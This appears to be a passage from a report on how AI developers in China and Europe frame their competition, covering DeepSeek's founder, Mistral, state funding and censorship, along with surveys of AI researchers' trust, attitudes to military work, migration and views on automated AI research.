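DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm and had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by 2021. Yu (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, asked Liang why such a fund wanted to build large AI models, and he cited curiosity. He wanted to test the conjecture that human thought is essentially language, and to study GPT-4's mysteries while reproducing it. "If we have to find a commercial reason, we probably can't," he said, because basic research pays badly. He compared his chips to a piano that a family buys because it can afford one and has people eager to play it.

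In the interview, Liang described the competition almost entirely in scientific terms. He mentioned China mainly as a place to hire, and treated OpenAI as the group that had shown the way. He may have had no other account to give, because the venture capitalists he had approached wanted quick products and a way to sell their shares, and he had concluded that they would rarely pay for research. A research mission also appeals to young graduates, as OpenAI's did in 2015. But High-Flyer was spending its own money, so the interview is better evidence of what he believed than most mission statements are of their writers' beliefs.

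By July 2024 DeepSeek had started a price war by charging one yuan per million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) for its V2 model, about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance matched it, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their prices too. In an interview that month, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said that he was aiming for AGI and that taking customers was not his main purpose. He also talked a good deal about China, which he said "should gradually become a contributor instead of freeriding." In his view, the real gap between China and the United States was between imitation and originality, rather than the one or two years people often cite.

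The interviewer had prompted some of this by asking why DeepSeek did not build applications like most Chinese companies. Even so, Liang's national frame differs a lot from Washington's. He blamed Chinese companies for spending thirty years making money from other people's inventions, and he credited "Western-led tech communities" with the progress those companies had relied on. For him, China wins when its researchers produce ideas that others follow, a scientific goal it can reach without the United States losing anything.

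He also asked the Chinese government for nothing. The only policy he complained about was American. He said that DeepSeek's problem had never been money, but bans on shipments of advanced chips. His diagnosis of China's weakness matched the State Council's admission in 2017 that the country lacked major original results. He may have been repeating an official aim, or he may equally have noticed the same weakness himself. Since High-Flyer was still DeepSeek's only funder, state money can't explain why he had begun to talk about China.

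Liang called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". He said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing and that researchers enjoy seeing others follow their work. He also argued, on business grounds, that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage and that a company's lasting value is in its team. Yang (2026) instead describes Chinese open source as a practice that the state has turned to its own ends, including technological self-reliance and competition with American dominance. Both accounts could be right, because a government can use a practice that companies adopted for other reasons, and Yang's argument is more about China's strategy than any founder's motives.

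### DeepSeek after R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Liu and Widder report that China's state news agency, Xinhua, celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere".

The Chinese government had noticed Liang as well. He attended a symposium on government policy with academics, officials and heads of state-owned companies, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. He said little in public, so other people decided what DeepSeek stood for. UTS's *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?* draws on his interviews and stresses curiosity and the desire to create. Bloomberg reporters spoke to dozens of people who knew his work, and one reporter concluded that DeepSeek was "a sort of a mission to establish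 China in AI". The 2024 interview supports both readings, because Liang thought China would establish itself through original research.

DeepSeek took state money in 2026, in its first outside funding round. The round raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang, 10 billion from Tencent and one billion, or about two percent, from the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, according to Sinocism (2026). *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang repeatedly told investors he was still committed to AGI. A later round, in October, raised nearly $16 billion from investors that included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*.

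Liang was already looking for funders in 2023, and in 2024 he said only that he would not raise money in the short term. His interviews were thus less absolute than the old principle of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization" that Sinocism's source says he broke with in the first round. The real change seems to be that he could not find patient investors before and now has a long queue of them.

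### The leaked investor meeting

In July 2026 a transcript of a four-hour meeting between Liang and the first-round investors spread across the Chinese internet. DeepSeek has not confirmed it, and Bloomberg could not verify the posts about it, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Pauses Funding Round After Viral Comments on US-China AI Competition* (2026). DeepSeek then suspended its next round, reportedly because the posts displeased Liang. The suspension suggests the transcript is genuine, though a forgery might have displeased him just as much.

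If the leaked transcript is genuine, Liang told investors much the same about money as he had told journalists. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, highlights the word "restraint", which is unusual in a technology founder. In the version edited by Wu (2026), in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, Liang says that his priority is to raise the odds of building AGI, not to increase DeepSeek's share of the profits, and that companies that take less will defeat those that take more. This might alarm an investor, which is some evidence that he was sincere. But he also promised that AGI would be worth so much that nobody needed to worry yet about how the profits were shared, and that promise would appeal strongly to investors.

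He spoke in much more national terms than before when he discussed chips. He thought there was now "a historic opportunity" to replace foreign AI chips with Chinese ones, and that Nvidia was "digging its own grave". He also described the competition as a gap between countries. He said DeepSeek was up to two years behind America, had reached that point with a twentieth of America's computing power, and should aim to cut the gap to six months or even three. He expected China to become the world's largest and cheapest producer of AI, as it already is for many other goods.

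Some of this was salesmanship. Liang said Huawei's newest system could fully replace Nvidia's in performance and price, yet he also said four Huawei chips equal one of Nvidia's. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, investors asked more about training on Chinese chips than about anything else. In the same account, Liang said larger Chinese internet companies need Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek does, because DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips". He said DeepSeek buys from Huawei mainly to support a domestic hardware industry. That spending would benefit the country and DeepSeek's competitors, but also DeepSeek itself, which would have a second supplier if it could no longer get noncompliant chips.

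The national language was strongest on chips, where the state spends most. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* finds that Beijing supports each layer of the industry differently and gives semiconductors the heaviest support. That fits the idea that developers use national language where state support is greatest. But American export controls also hurt DeepSeek's access to chips, and Liang gave that as the reason. In a normal market, he said, Chinese chips would struggle to replace Nvidia's, but companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to use them. A founder with no interest in pleasing Beijing would have had the same reason to hope that Huawei succeeds.

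Liang was asked whether DeepSeek could be another Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the American telephone company AT&T. He said that DeepSeek has to support itself because "the government won't give me a single cent", in The Low Down's translation. He probably meant that nobody would rescue the company if it ran out of money. Taken literally, the remark is hard to reconcile with the national fund's billion yuan, although that was an investment and not a gift. Chinese government bodies had also connected DeepSeek's models to their systems in 2025, but the models are free to install, so this brought the company prestige and little revenue. The remark would have been less convincing by October, when state-backed institutions were among the investors in a much larger funding round.

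### Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba and Moonshot

Liang could ignore investors for three years because he owned a hedge fund. Other Chinese developers needed customers or outside capital sooner. Zhipu, which came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, took money from the investment funds of several Chinese cities before it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax listed there the same month.

Zhipu and MiniMax both present AGI as their goal, but their businesses are quite different. Zhipu earned most of its revenue by installing models on the machines of Chinese companies and institutions, while MiniMax earned most of its outside mainland China, largely from consumer apps. Describing AI as a national project would suit Zhipu's customers but could put off MiniMax's. The two companies have the same government and much the same technical ambition, so whether this description is useful to a company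 depends on more than state support.

Alibaba has described its AGI goal to shareholders in commercial terms. On an earnings call in February 2025, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary objective and pointed to the share of the world's economic output that it could affect or replace. On this view, the market for AGI is human wages. Moonshot, an Alibaba-backed company that makes the Kimi models, also says it is pursuing AGI.

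These companies mostly compete with one another. In 2024 Liang expected two or three of the six other Chinese model start-ups to survive, and in 2026 he said that three or four serious competitors would remain in China. He complained that too many Chinese companies were spreading the country's resources thin by doing the same work, while in America perhaps three companies did it. This was a national argument for consolidation, which would also help his own company if it survived, as he expected.

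Much of what is called "state" support is local. DeepSeek is one of the "Six Little Dragons", a group of young Hangzhou companies. At the World Internet Conference, Wang Xingxing, the founder of a robot maker in the same group, thanked the city for its support, according to Geopolitechs' *Full Transcript*. A founder can depend heavily on officials and still have little reason to talk about China's place in the world.

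Some researchers think Chinese companies have their own version of the American race narrative. UCHRI's *The Fiction of "Socialist AI"* describes a research project which argues that companies invoke "socialist AI" to justify insecure work and expansion for profit, while the state uses the same phrase to strengthen its authority. American critics similarly argue that developers present private interests as a public cause. Liang is a poor example of the Chinese version, because in both of his interviews and the leaked remarks he talks about curiosity, originality and chips, and hardly at all about socialism.

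### Are Chinese developers running several races?

Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not trying to reach AGI. They want AI to improve factories, hospitals, laboratories and government services. He argued that China's AI industry as a whole is running several races:

- **Efficiency.** Chinese developers try to get more from fewer chips. DeepSeek designed a cheaper form of attention, the step in which a model relates the parts of a text to each other, and Zhipu adopted it. Alibaba and Moonshot store the numbers in their models less precisely to save memory.
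- **Adoption.** They give models away so that people everywhere will build on them. Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service.
- **Physical machines.** Companies and officials are putting AI into cars, drones and robots. One company, Unitree, said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

He treated the effort to make chips at home as a further contest, and compared that one to the Manhattan Project.

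The spending figures support him. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, and the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026. A country that intended to win a contest of computing power would presumably spend more. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* similarly argues that American strategy may focus too much on one dimension of the competition. Its author spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, and so knows the subject but may also prefer a less hostile policy.

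The founders, however, say they want AGI. Chan concedes this about DeepSeek and Alibaba, and attributes their work on efficiency largely to necessity. Liang agrees, and told investors that "what stops our Scaling is actually compute," meaning that he would train larger models if he had the chips. Efficiency therefore looks more like DeepSeek's way of staying in the same race with fewer resources than like a separate race. Adoption can also help it stay in the race, since paying customers help fund its research.

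Chan's argument is strongest for the government and the many companies that build robots or apply other people's models, and weaker for the few developers with the most advanced models. An American official who worries about DeepSeek's ambitions understands them correctly, but it would be a mistake to assume that Beijing shares them or has funded them on the American scale.

Anthropic has accused several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of large-scale distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. If this is true, DeepSeek has done some of the imitation that Liang deplored, which complicates its description of itself. Chan takes the accusations seriously but says distillation can't fully explain the Chinese laboratories' progress, since American researchers recognise innovations in their published work. Under the scientific frame, a laboratory can deserve credit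 for a new method and blame for how it obtained its training data.

### How officials and online publics described DeepSeek

Liu and Widder studied the reaction to DeepSeek in the months after R1's release by comparing US government documents, Chinese state media, and posts on Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They looked at how each source tied physical things to political stories: chips to sovereignty, data centres to scale, and model weights to openness. The study is about officials and online publics, and contains no evidence on what developers believe.

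Reactions to DeepSeek's chip show the differences most clearly. DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia's H800, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to sell in China under American export rules. US officials saw the chip as a gap in the controls and DeepSeek's success as a reason to tighten them. Xinhua's website described the controls as a failed blockade and wrote that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that they could hold China back. Redditors mostly discussed Nvidia's share price. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software.

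In the leaked transcript, Liang says DeepSeek already barely depended on Nvidia's software when it trained V3, the base model for R1. The engineers on Zhihu had less reason than he did to impress investors.

State media also used language that Liang had used earlier. In February 2025 Xinhua wrote on its website that Chinese companies had gone from beneficiaries of the open-source community to contributors, and had broken through a "technology blockade". Liang had drawn the same contrast between freeriding and contributing seven months before, but had not mentioned a blockade. Xinhua's editors may have borrowed the contrast from him, or both may have drawn on a complaint that was common in Chinese technology circles. Either way, DeepSeek did not simply take its national description from the state.

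Liu and Widder argue that talk of a race justifies spending and restrictions, which people then cite as proof of the race. They don't treat the race as a fact that the commentary merely describes. They found that neither government gave up its belief in scale after R1, even though R1 seemed to show that a developer could do well with much less. US officials concluded that America needed more energy and faster construction. This is good evidence that officials fitted R1 into what they already thought. But a comparison of texts can't show whether the two countries are competing, and Redditors who discuss Nvidia's shares may do so because they own the stock, not because they have rejected the idea of an arms race.

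### Mistral and European sovereignty

Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. Mistral describes its competition in European terms and wants Europeans to stop depending on foreign companies, most of them American. The usual word for this is sovereignty, which New America's *DeepSeek's Disruption* (2025) describes as a contest between nations for control over AI capabilities, data flows and infrastructure.

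In the 2023 memo they used to seek their first investors, Mistral's founders presented the company as a European contender in a field of American companies. Much of its state support came later. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, joined a later funding round in 2024, and in February 2025 President Macron urged the French to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. By early 2026 the French armed forces ministry had signed an agreement to use Mistral's models. But the company had political connections from the beginning. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, was an early adviser and shareholder.

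Mistral has asked for changes to EU rules in much the way American companies have asked for relief from state laws. In 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Mistral argued that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying models, and the French government took a similar position. In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and the heads of dozens of other European companies asked the European Commission to pause the law's main obligations for two years. In both cases the worry was that strict rules would leave Europe behind. An American lobbyist could make the same argument about the United States falling behind China.

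Critics doubted the argument's sincerity in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, including a small investment, weeks after the EU had settled the text of the Act. Some members of the European Parliament felt they had weakened the law to protect a leading European company that was now helping Microsoft. Mistral could answer that it could not grow without Microsoft's customers and computers. Still, the deal shows that Mistral's idea of sovereignty allows considerable dependence on American companies.

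The same is true of Mistral's computing capacity. In June 2025 Mistral announced a European computing service as an alternative to foreign cloud companies, and planned to run it on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia is also a shareholder in Mistral, as is Andreessen Horowitz, which paid for the website warning Californians that regulation would let China take the lead. An investor can consistently support both American dominance and European independence if its aim is to earn a good return from each.

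The sovereignty argument doesn't particularly favour Mistral in one respect. A government that wants to run AI on its own machines, where no foreign company can switch it off, needs open weights, but not necessarily European ones. DeepSeek's would do for many purposes. Mistral therefore has to argue that it matters who trained the model, or that Europe must keep the ability to train models. Both arguments are reasonable, and they support public funding for European research more clearly than they support lighter rules.

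### State support, censorship and translation

DeepSeek and Mistral both described their competition in national terms without waiting for state money. The American cases show this less clearly, because companies there mostly talked about China while asking for something. Liang talked about China's place in research in 2024 without requesting anything, and there is little reason to think he didn't mean it. Mistral is closer to the American pattern, since it had investors to win over when it first presented itself as Europe's contender. But these national descriptions can't be only a reaction to China, because the rivals differ so much from country to country. Liang at first saw China's own habit of copying as the obstacle, while for Mistral it is American dominance.

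This comparison is less reliable for China, because founders there can't say whatever they like. In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Within days the authorities halted the share offering of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and Ma largely disappeared from public life. Other founders have probably become more careful about what they say. The formal rules on speech are clearer for AI models than for the people who build them. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* describes how the chatbot Ernie responded to awkward questions by suggesting another topic or restarting the conversation.

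Silence is therefore hard to interpret. According to ChinaTalk, the dangers of AGI never came up in Liang's four-hour meeting. He may not worry about them, or he may have seen no benefit in raising them. His patriotic remarks are also ambiguous, since they were safe to make and the national fund was investing in that round. Remarks that carried some risk are more informative. Few founders would invent the admission about noncompliant chips, which could cause trouble for DeepSeek in both countries. The leak was also awkwardly timed, coming days after Xi Jinping gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which DigiChina's *Forum* calls a crucial venue for Beijing to offer an alternative model of global AI development.

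Censorship also affects what Zhihu can show, because moderators may have removed posts before researchers saw them. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024) cites an earlier study which found that discussion of AI on the messaging service WeChat was surprisingly close to the account in People's Daily. Engineers on Zhihu, by contrast, departed from the official line on chips. These findings don't contradict each other, because the platforms have different users and the studies cover different subjects, but neither can be taken to represent Chinese opinion in general.

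Translation also adds errors. Jack Clark's remark about DeepSeek's staff was translated from English into Chinese and back, and it appears in ChinaTalk's version of the 2024 interview once as "unfathomable geniuses" and once as "inscrutable wizards". The leaked transcript comes from unofficial recordings and went through several editors. It quotes Liang as calling a refusal to open-source a concession, which is nearly the opposite of what he says elsewhere. Sinocism's version was produced by Claude, a model made by one of DeepSeek's competitors. Liang's main positions recur in every version, so these problems don't obscure them. But his exact wording is too uncertain to count his references to America, as one can with OpenAI's letter to the White House, or to base an argument on whether he said "opportunity" or "mission".

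## Surveys and interviews: what AI researchers say about companies, countries and science

Executives and founders made nearly all the statements compared so far. Their researchers and engineers may see the competition differently, depending on how strongly they identify with a group, meaning how much they count its success as their own. A researcher at Google DeepMind probably identifies to some extent with Google, with Britain and with machine learning as a profession.

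Psychologists who study organisations measure how strongly employees identify with their company by asking how far they agree with statements such as "This company's successes are my successes." A direct test for AI researchers would ask the same about their company, their country and their field, and then present cases where the three loyalties conflict. For example, it could ask a researcher at OpenAI how she would feel if Anthropic published a result she had been working towards. This would be bad news if she identified mainly with OpenAI, but fairly good news if she identified mainly with the United States. If she identified with her profession, it would be good news even if the result had come from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The test would be imperfect, because scientists who care only about science also hate it when someone else publishes a result first.

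None of the surveys and interview studies below includes a question like this. They cover trust, military work, moving abroad and the future of AI research, so their evidence about identification is indirect.

### Whom machine learning researchers trusted in 2019

In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). They invited 3,030 researchers, and 524 (17 percent) answered at least part. Four fifths of the respondents worked in universities and about a third in industry, including some who worked in both. Respondents were more often PhD students and less often highly cited than those who didn't reply.

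Zhang and colleagues asked AI researchers to imagine that various organisations could strongly shape advanced AI, and to say how much they would trust each to do so in the public's best interests. The scale ran from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). Each person rated five organisations chosen at random, so most scores are based on 100 to 135 people's ratings. Zhang and colleagues compared these scores with a 2018 survey in which 2,000 American adults answered similar questions.

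| Organisation | Researchers, 2019 | US public, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organisations | 2.12 | 1.35 |
| An intergovernmental research body similar to CERN | 2.08 | 1.30 |
| European Union | 1.98 | Not compared |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 | Not compared |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.26 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 | Not compared |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.05 |
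| Amazon | 0.88 | 1.22 |
| US military | 0.73 (only those working in the US) | 1.56 |
| Tencent | 0.69 | Not compared |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Baidu | 0.50 | Not compared |
| Chinese government | 0.38 | Not compared |

The researchers' average trust in the United Nations was 1.74, compared with 1.06 for the American public, on a scale where 1 means "not too much trust" and 2 means "a fair amount". The average researcher was therefore closer to "a fair amount", while the average American was close to "not too much". The difference of 0.68 is unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard errors are 0.08 and 0.03 and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.51 to 0.85.

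Nationality might explain part of the difference. The researchers worked in 27 countries, and Europeans may trust the UN more than Americans do, whatever their profession. The comparison for the US military is less affected by this because it includes only researchers who work in the United States. They gave the military 0.73, against 1.56 from the public. Even so, many AI researchers in America come from abroad, and only 56 people answered.

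These scores are what one would expect from people who identify with science more than with a country, but the question measures trust in an organisation's motives and competence, not loyalty to it. A patriotic American could think the army would handle advanced AI badly, and a researcher could trust the UN without feeling attached to it. Someone with little trust in the US government could also still see the competition as one between countries. The researchers gave the US government 0.94 and the Chinese government 0.38, so someone who distrusts both could still much prefer that the US develop advanced AI first.

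The ratings of companies are now mostly of historical interest, because they date from three years before ChatGPT, when Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek did not yet exist. OpenAI, which had added a for-profit arm six months before the ratings, received the highest rating of any company.

#### Competition between the United States and China

Zhang and colleagues also asked how important it was for companies and governments to carefully manage each of 13 issues over the next ten years. AI researchers rated "Reducing risks from US-China competition over AI" lowest, at 1.77 out of 3, well below the next lowest issue, bias in hiring, at 2.18. The American public rated it 2.52, about the same as the other issues.

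Researchers who gave the issue a low score may have thought the race was a fiction, but they may also have wanted America to win it and seen nothing to reduce, or, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, thought the risks were real but beyond the power of companies and governments to manage. Respondents with a first degree from China rated the issue higher (2.26) than those with one from the United States (1.90), but the groups had only 17 and 39 people, respectively, and the difference isn't statistically significant.

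The survey's one better clue about national loyalty is that researchers educated in China trusted both Western and Chinese companies more than those educated in America did, and distinguished less between the two. If researchers simply favoured their own country's companies, those educated in America would have trusted Western companies more. Most of those with Chinese degrees had probably left China, however, since only 21 people in the sample were working there, and emigrants may be unusual in their loyalties.

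#### Weapons, surveillance and logistics

The researchers' views on military work depended heavily on the use. Zhang and colleagues asked whether they supported other researchers in their country of work developing three kinds of technology for its armed forces or intelligence agencies. The scale ran from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

| Use | Average score | Strongly opposed |
|---|---|---|
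| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% |
| Logistics for the military | 0.5 | 6% |

All three cases benefit the country where the respondent works, so someone guided only by loyalty to that country would have little reason to distinguish so sharply between them. Most respondents evidently had other principles that could outweigh that loyalty. About 31 percent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25 percent said they would speak out publicly. It is easy to say this in a survey, but there was a recent precedent in the protests at Google over the Pentagon's drone footage project. Google's decision to let that contract lapse was supported by 59 percent of respondents and opposed by 9 percent.

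#### Sharing research

The evidence for a professional identity is perhaps strongest in the questions about publication. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between university and industry researchers over how openly to share their work. Of all respondents, 84 percent thought that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22 percent said the same of the trained model. So even in 2019, when few models were worth much money, most of these researchers expected a developer to describe its methods but did not think it always had to release its weights. A majority (59 percent) also wanted institutions to discuss the ethics of potentially harmful work before it is published.

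### Working for the Pentagon

The best survey of company staff, rather than conference authors, comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a survey emailed between March and May 2020 to about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies, of whom 160, or 4 percent, responded. The title quotes one respondent's best reason for taking Pentagon money and another's best reason for refusing it.

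Some 38 percent felt positive about working on a Pentagon-funded project, nearly 40 percent were neutral, and less than a quarter felt negative. Aiken and colleagues summarise this as most being positive or neutral, though it is equally true that most were negative or neutral. The low response rate makes either summary doubtful, since people with strong feelings about the military might be more or less inclined to reply. Aiken and colleagues also tried an invitation that didn't mention defence or national security, and the response rate didn't discernibly change, which is mildly reassuring.

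#### Patriotism and interesting problems

How important patriotism appears in this survey depends on how the question was asked. When respondents gave the most convincing reason for such work in their own words, about 65 percent mentioned doing good, most commonly for the country, and about 40 percent mentioned research or funding. When they chose from a list, interesting problems came first, followed by access to unique resources, and just under half picked civic duty. They could pick as many reasons as they liked, so these motives don't exclude each other.

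People with positive and negative views of Pentagon work chose civic duty at statistically similar rates, which was true of no other benefit listed. Half of the 34 respondents with positive views also chose advancing the Pentagon's mission, while none of the 17 with negative views did. These groups are very small, but it seems that some people who felt a duty to their country didn't think working for its military was a good way to fulfil it. If so, a survey about military work will underestimate how many researchers identify with their country.

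Aiken and colleagues also asked what would make people more willing to work on such a project. A greater threat from foreign adversaries would sway 40 percent of those who already felt positive, but only 9 percent of those who felt negative. So the argument that executives use most in Washington would mostly have persuaded staff who were already in favor. A global benefit, such as humanitarian relief, was the most popular factor in both groups.

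An experiment within the survey had a similar result. Each respondent read one of five descriptions of a contract that their employer might bid for. For a project to predict extreme weather for disaster relief, 86 percent were willing to work on an American version and 81 percent on one shared with allies. For a project to give American soldiers augmented reality headsets for the battlefield, 42 percent were willing. Willingness differed significantly with the project's purpose, but not with whether it served America alone or its allies too. Only 19 to 27 people read each description, so the experiment could have missed a modest preference for American-only or shared projects.

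#### Trust in one's own employer

More than three quarters of respondents trusted their own employer a fair amount or a great deal to develop AI in the public interest, about as many as trusted universities. Only a minority trusted American technology companies in general. Since most respondents worked for such companies, many must have trusted their own company more than the others.

This is the closest these surveys come to measuring identification with a company, and it suggests that respondents identified with their employers a good deal. But other things could also explain the result. People tend to join companies they approve of, they know their own employer's good intentions better than its competitors', and they may find it uncomfortable to admit working somewhere untrustworthy. Only 75 people answered the question, and they worked at many different companies, so a wider survey would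 be needed to show whether staff at OpenAI or Anthropic feel the same way.

#### Engineers who see China as a threat

CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares these results with a larger 2021 survey by the RAND Corporation. RAND collected 1,178 responses from three groups of software engineers: graduates of top computer science departments, employees of large Silicon Valley companies, and employees of defence contractors. Most were comfortable with a wide variety of military uses of AI, but 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force unsupervised. Machine learning researchers had given similar answers two years earlier.

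More than 75 percent of each group saw China and Russia as serious threats to the United States, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, and nearly 90 percent of participants thought military force would be justified to defend the country and its NATO allies. So most of these engineers accepted an important premise of the national frame. Fewer than 2 percent of the Silicon Valley respondents had served in the armed forces, compared with almost 20 percent at the contractors.

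But an engineer can regard China as a serious threat without thinking that a better chatbot is a defence against it. RAND's respondents were also software engineers in general, and only 1.1 percent of those invited replied. The survey shows that the national argument had a receptive audience inside technology companies, but not how many engineers thought of their own work in those terms.

The companies themselves seem to have had more practical concerns. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), a study based on a survey and interviews, finds that the cost and difficulty of carrying out a Pentagon contract matter more to AI firms than ethical objections do. No firm disagreed that ethics was important to it, though few companies would disagree with that. The respondents answered on behalf of their firms, whose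 views may differ from those of their engineers. For example, a firm could turn down the Pentagon over paperwork while its engineers objected to weapons.

### Moving between countries

Many AI researchers see some chance that they will move to another country, although those who identify strongly with one country might be expected to stay there or want to return. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) separately analysed the migration questions from Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey. Of the respondents living outside the United States, 58 percent saw more than a one-in-four chance of moving there within three years. Of those already in the United States, only 37 percent had no likely destination elsewhere.

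When asked what would matter in such a move, 91 percent of respondents chose professional opportunities, 79 percent lifestyle and culture, 66 percent the political climate and 60 percent personal relations. These answers suggest that researchers go where the work is, but wanting to help a country was not among the six reasons offered, so anyone with that motive had to write it in. "Political climate" is also ambiguous, because respondents could have meant anything from democracy to how a country treats foreigners.

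*Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) reports a survey of 254 people who had recently completed AI doctorates at leading American universities. Most respondents had stayed in the United States, and 74 percent of those who weren't yet citizens intended to apply for permanent residency or citizenship when they could. China appealed mainly to people who had studied there. Among respondents with a first degree from China, 53 percent thought they might well move to the country, far more than in the sample as a whole. Family is a simpler explanation for this than patriotism, though either is possible. Of the 43 respondents who had left the United States, half gave family reasons in their own words, 35 percent named research opportunities abroad, and 23 percent mentioned immigration problems.

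Applying for citizenship is a stronger sign of attachment to a country than taking a job there, though people may also apply to avoid dealing with visas. Of the non-citizen researchers surveyed who worked in the United States, 60 percent reported significant difficulties with its immigration system, and most of those said the difficulties made them more likely to leave. Making it easier to stay would presumably be the first step for a government that wanted researchers to identify with the United States.

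These answers date from 2019, but the American industry still depends heavily on foreign researchers. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) describes two studies showing that researchers born and educated in China have for years played major roles in leading American laboratories. They still do, despite the Trump administration's crackdown on immigration and what The Star calls growing anti-China sentiment in Silicon Valley. So when an executive says that America must beat China, some of the researchers expected to do it grew up in China. These findings don't show whose success those researchers count as their own. A researcher from Beijing may want America to win because she knows China's government well, or she may just want to do good research and find the rivalry a painful subject.

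### Inside and outside the leading companies

The most recent study of researchers' own views, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), is based on interviews about AI that does AI research. Of 182 people invited in August and September 2025, 25 agreed to talk for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at a frontier company, defined in the paper as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and four had left one. Nine were academics, and the rest worked at other companies or nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

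The clearest difference was between company researchers and academics. Every participant currently employed by a frontier company described regular discussions at work about AI that improves itself, and some said their leaders encouraged these discussions. Most saw a fairly clear path to such AI. The academics were more sceptical, and several saw major obstacles. One PhD student said that people who raise such ideas at a university risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". According to another participant, most AI researchers never think about the question.

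The participants offered several explanations. Some company researchers said they had seen confident objections repeatedly turn out to be false. Others pointed out that firm believers leave universities to join the companies. Sceptics replied that companies gain from exaggeration because they have investors to impress, and one professor described criticism as a habit in academia, where people who don't criticise appear not to know enough. Since then, AI has taken over a growing share of AI research, which supports the company researchers' view but doesn't show why they held it.

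Participants generally said that their colleagues thought as they did. People who identify with their company would probably agree in this way, but so would people who had seen the same unpublished results. The four former employees might have helped to show which explanation was right, because they had left the group but kept their knowledge. They had mixed views on how clear the path was, but four people are too few for a comparison, and some may have left because they already disagreed.

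#### Whom they saw as competitors

Field and colleagues did not ask whether the competition was between companies or countries, but participants' views partly showed when they discussed whether companies would sell an AI that could do AI research or keep it. In twelve interviews, people argued that a company would keep it to preserve its advantage over competitors. In ten, they mentioned scarce computing power, which a company could use for its own research or rent to customers. However, people in ten interviews expected financial pressure to force a release. "The labs need to and want to win against each other," a start-up founder said, adding that they also had to raise billions of dollars every year.

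Here researchers describe the competition largely in commercial terms, with other laboratories as rivals and governments mostly as regulators. One frontier company researcher expected that if a company kept such a system to itself, "the FBI would raid them". Six people worried that power would become concentrated, with the first company, nation or group to automate research pulling away from all the others. OpenAI's founders expressed the same fear in 2017, and it too applies equally whether the winner is a company or a state.

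A question about what companies will sell naturally gets an answer about business, so the study can't show that these researchers would reject describing the competition as one between countries. The interviewer opened by asking what had brought each person to their research and what motivated them. The answers would have been the most useful for measuring what the researchers identify with, but Field and colleagues don't report them.

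The sample also leans towards people who take the risks of AI seriously. The authors found ten participants through recommendations and professional contacts, including some from a programme that trains AI safety researchers and funded the study. One author developed the interview categories alone. Anthropic's model Claude sorted participants by their views for the charts, even though some of them were Anthropic employees. These are reasons not to make much of the exact counts, but they don't affect the quotations.

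### Chinese engineers and AI nationalism

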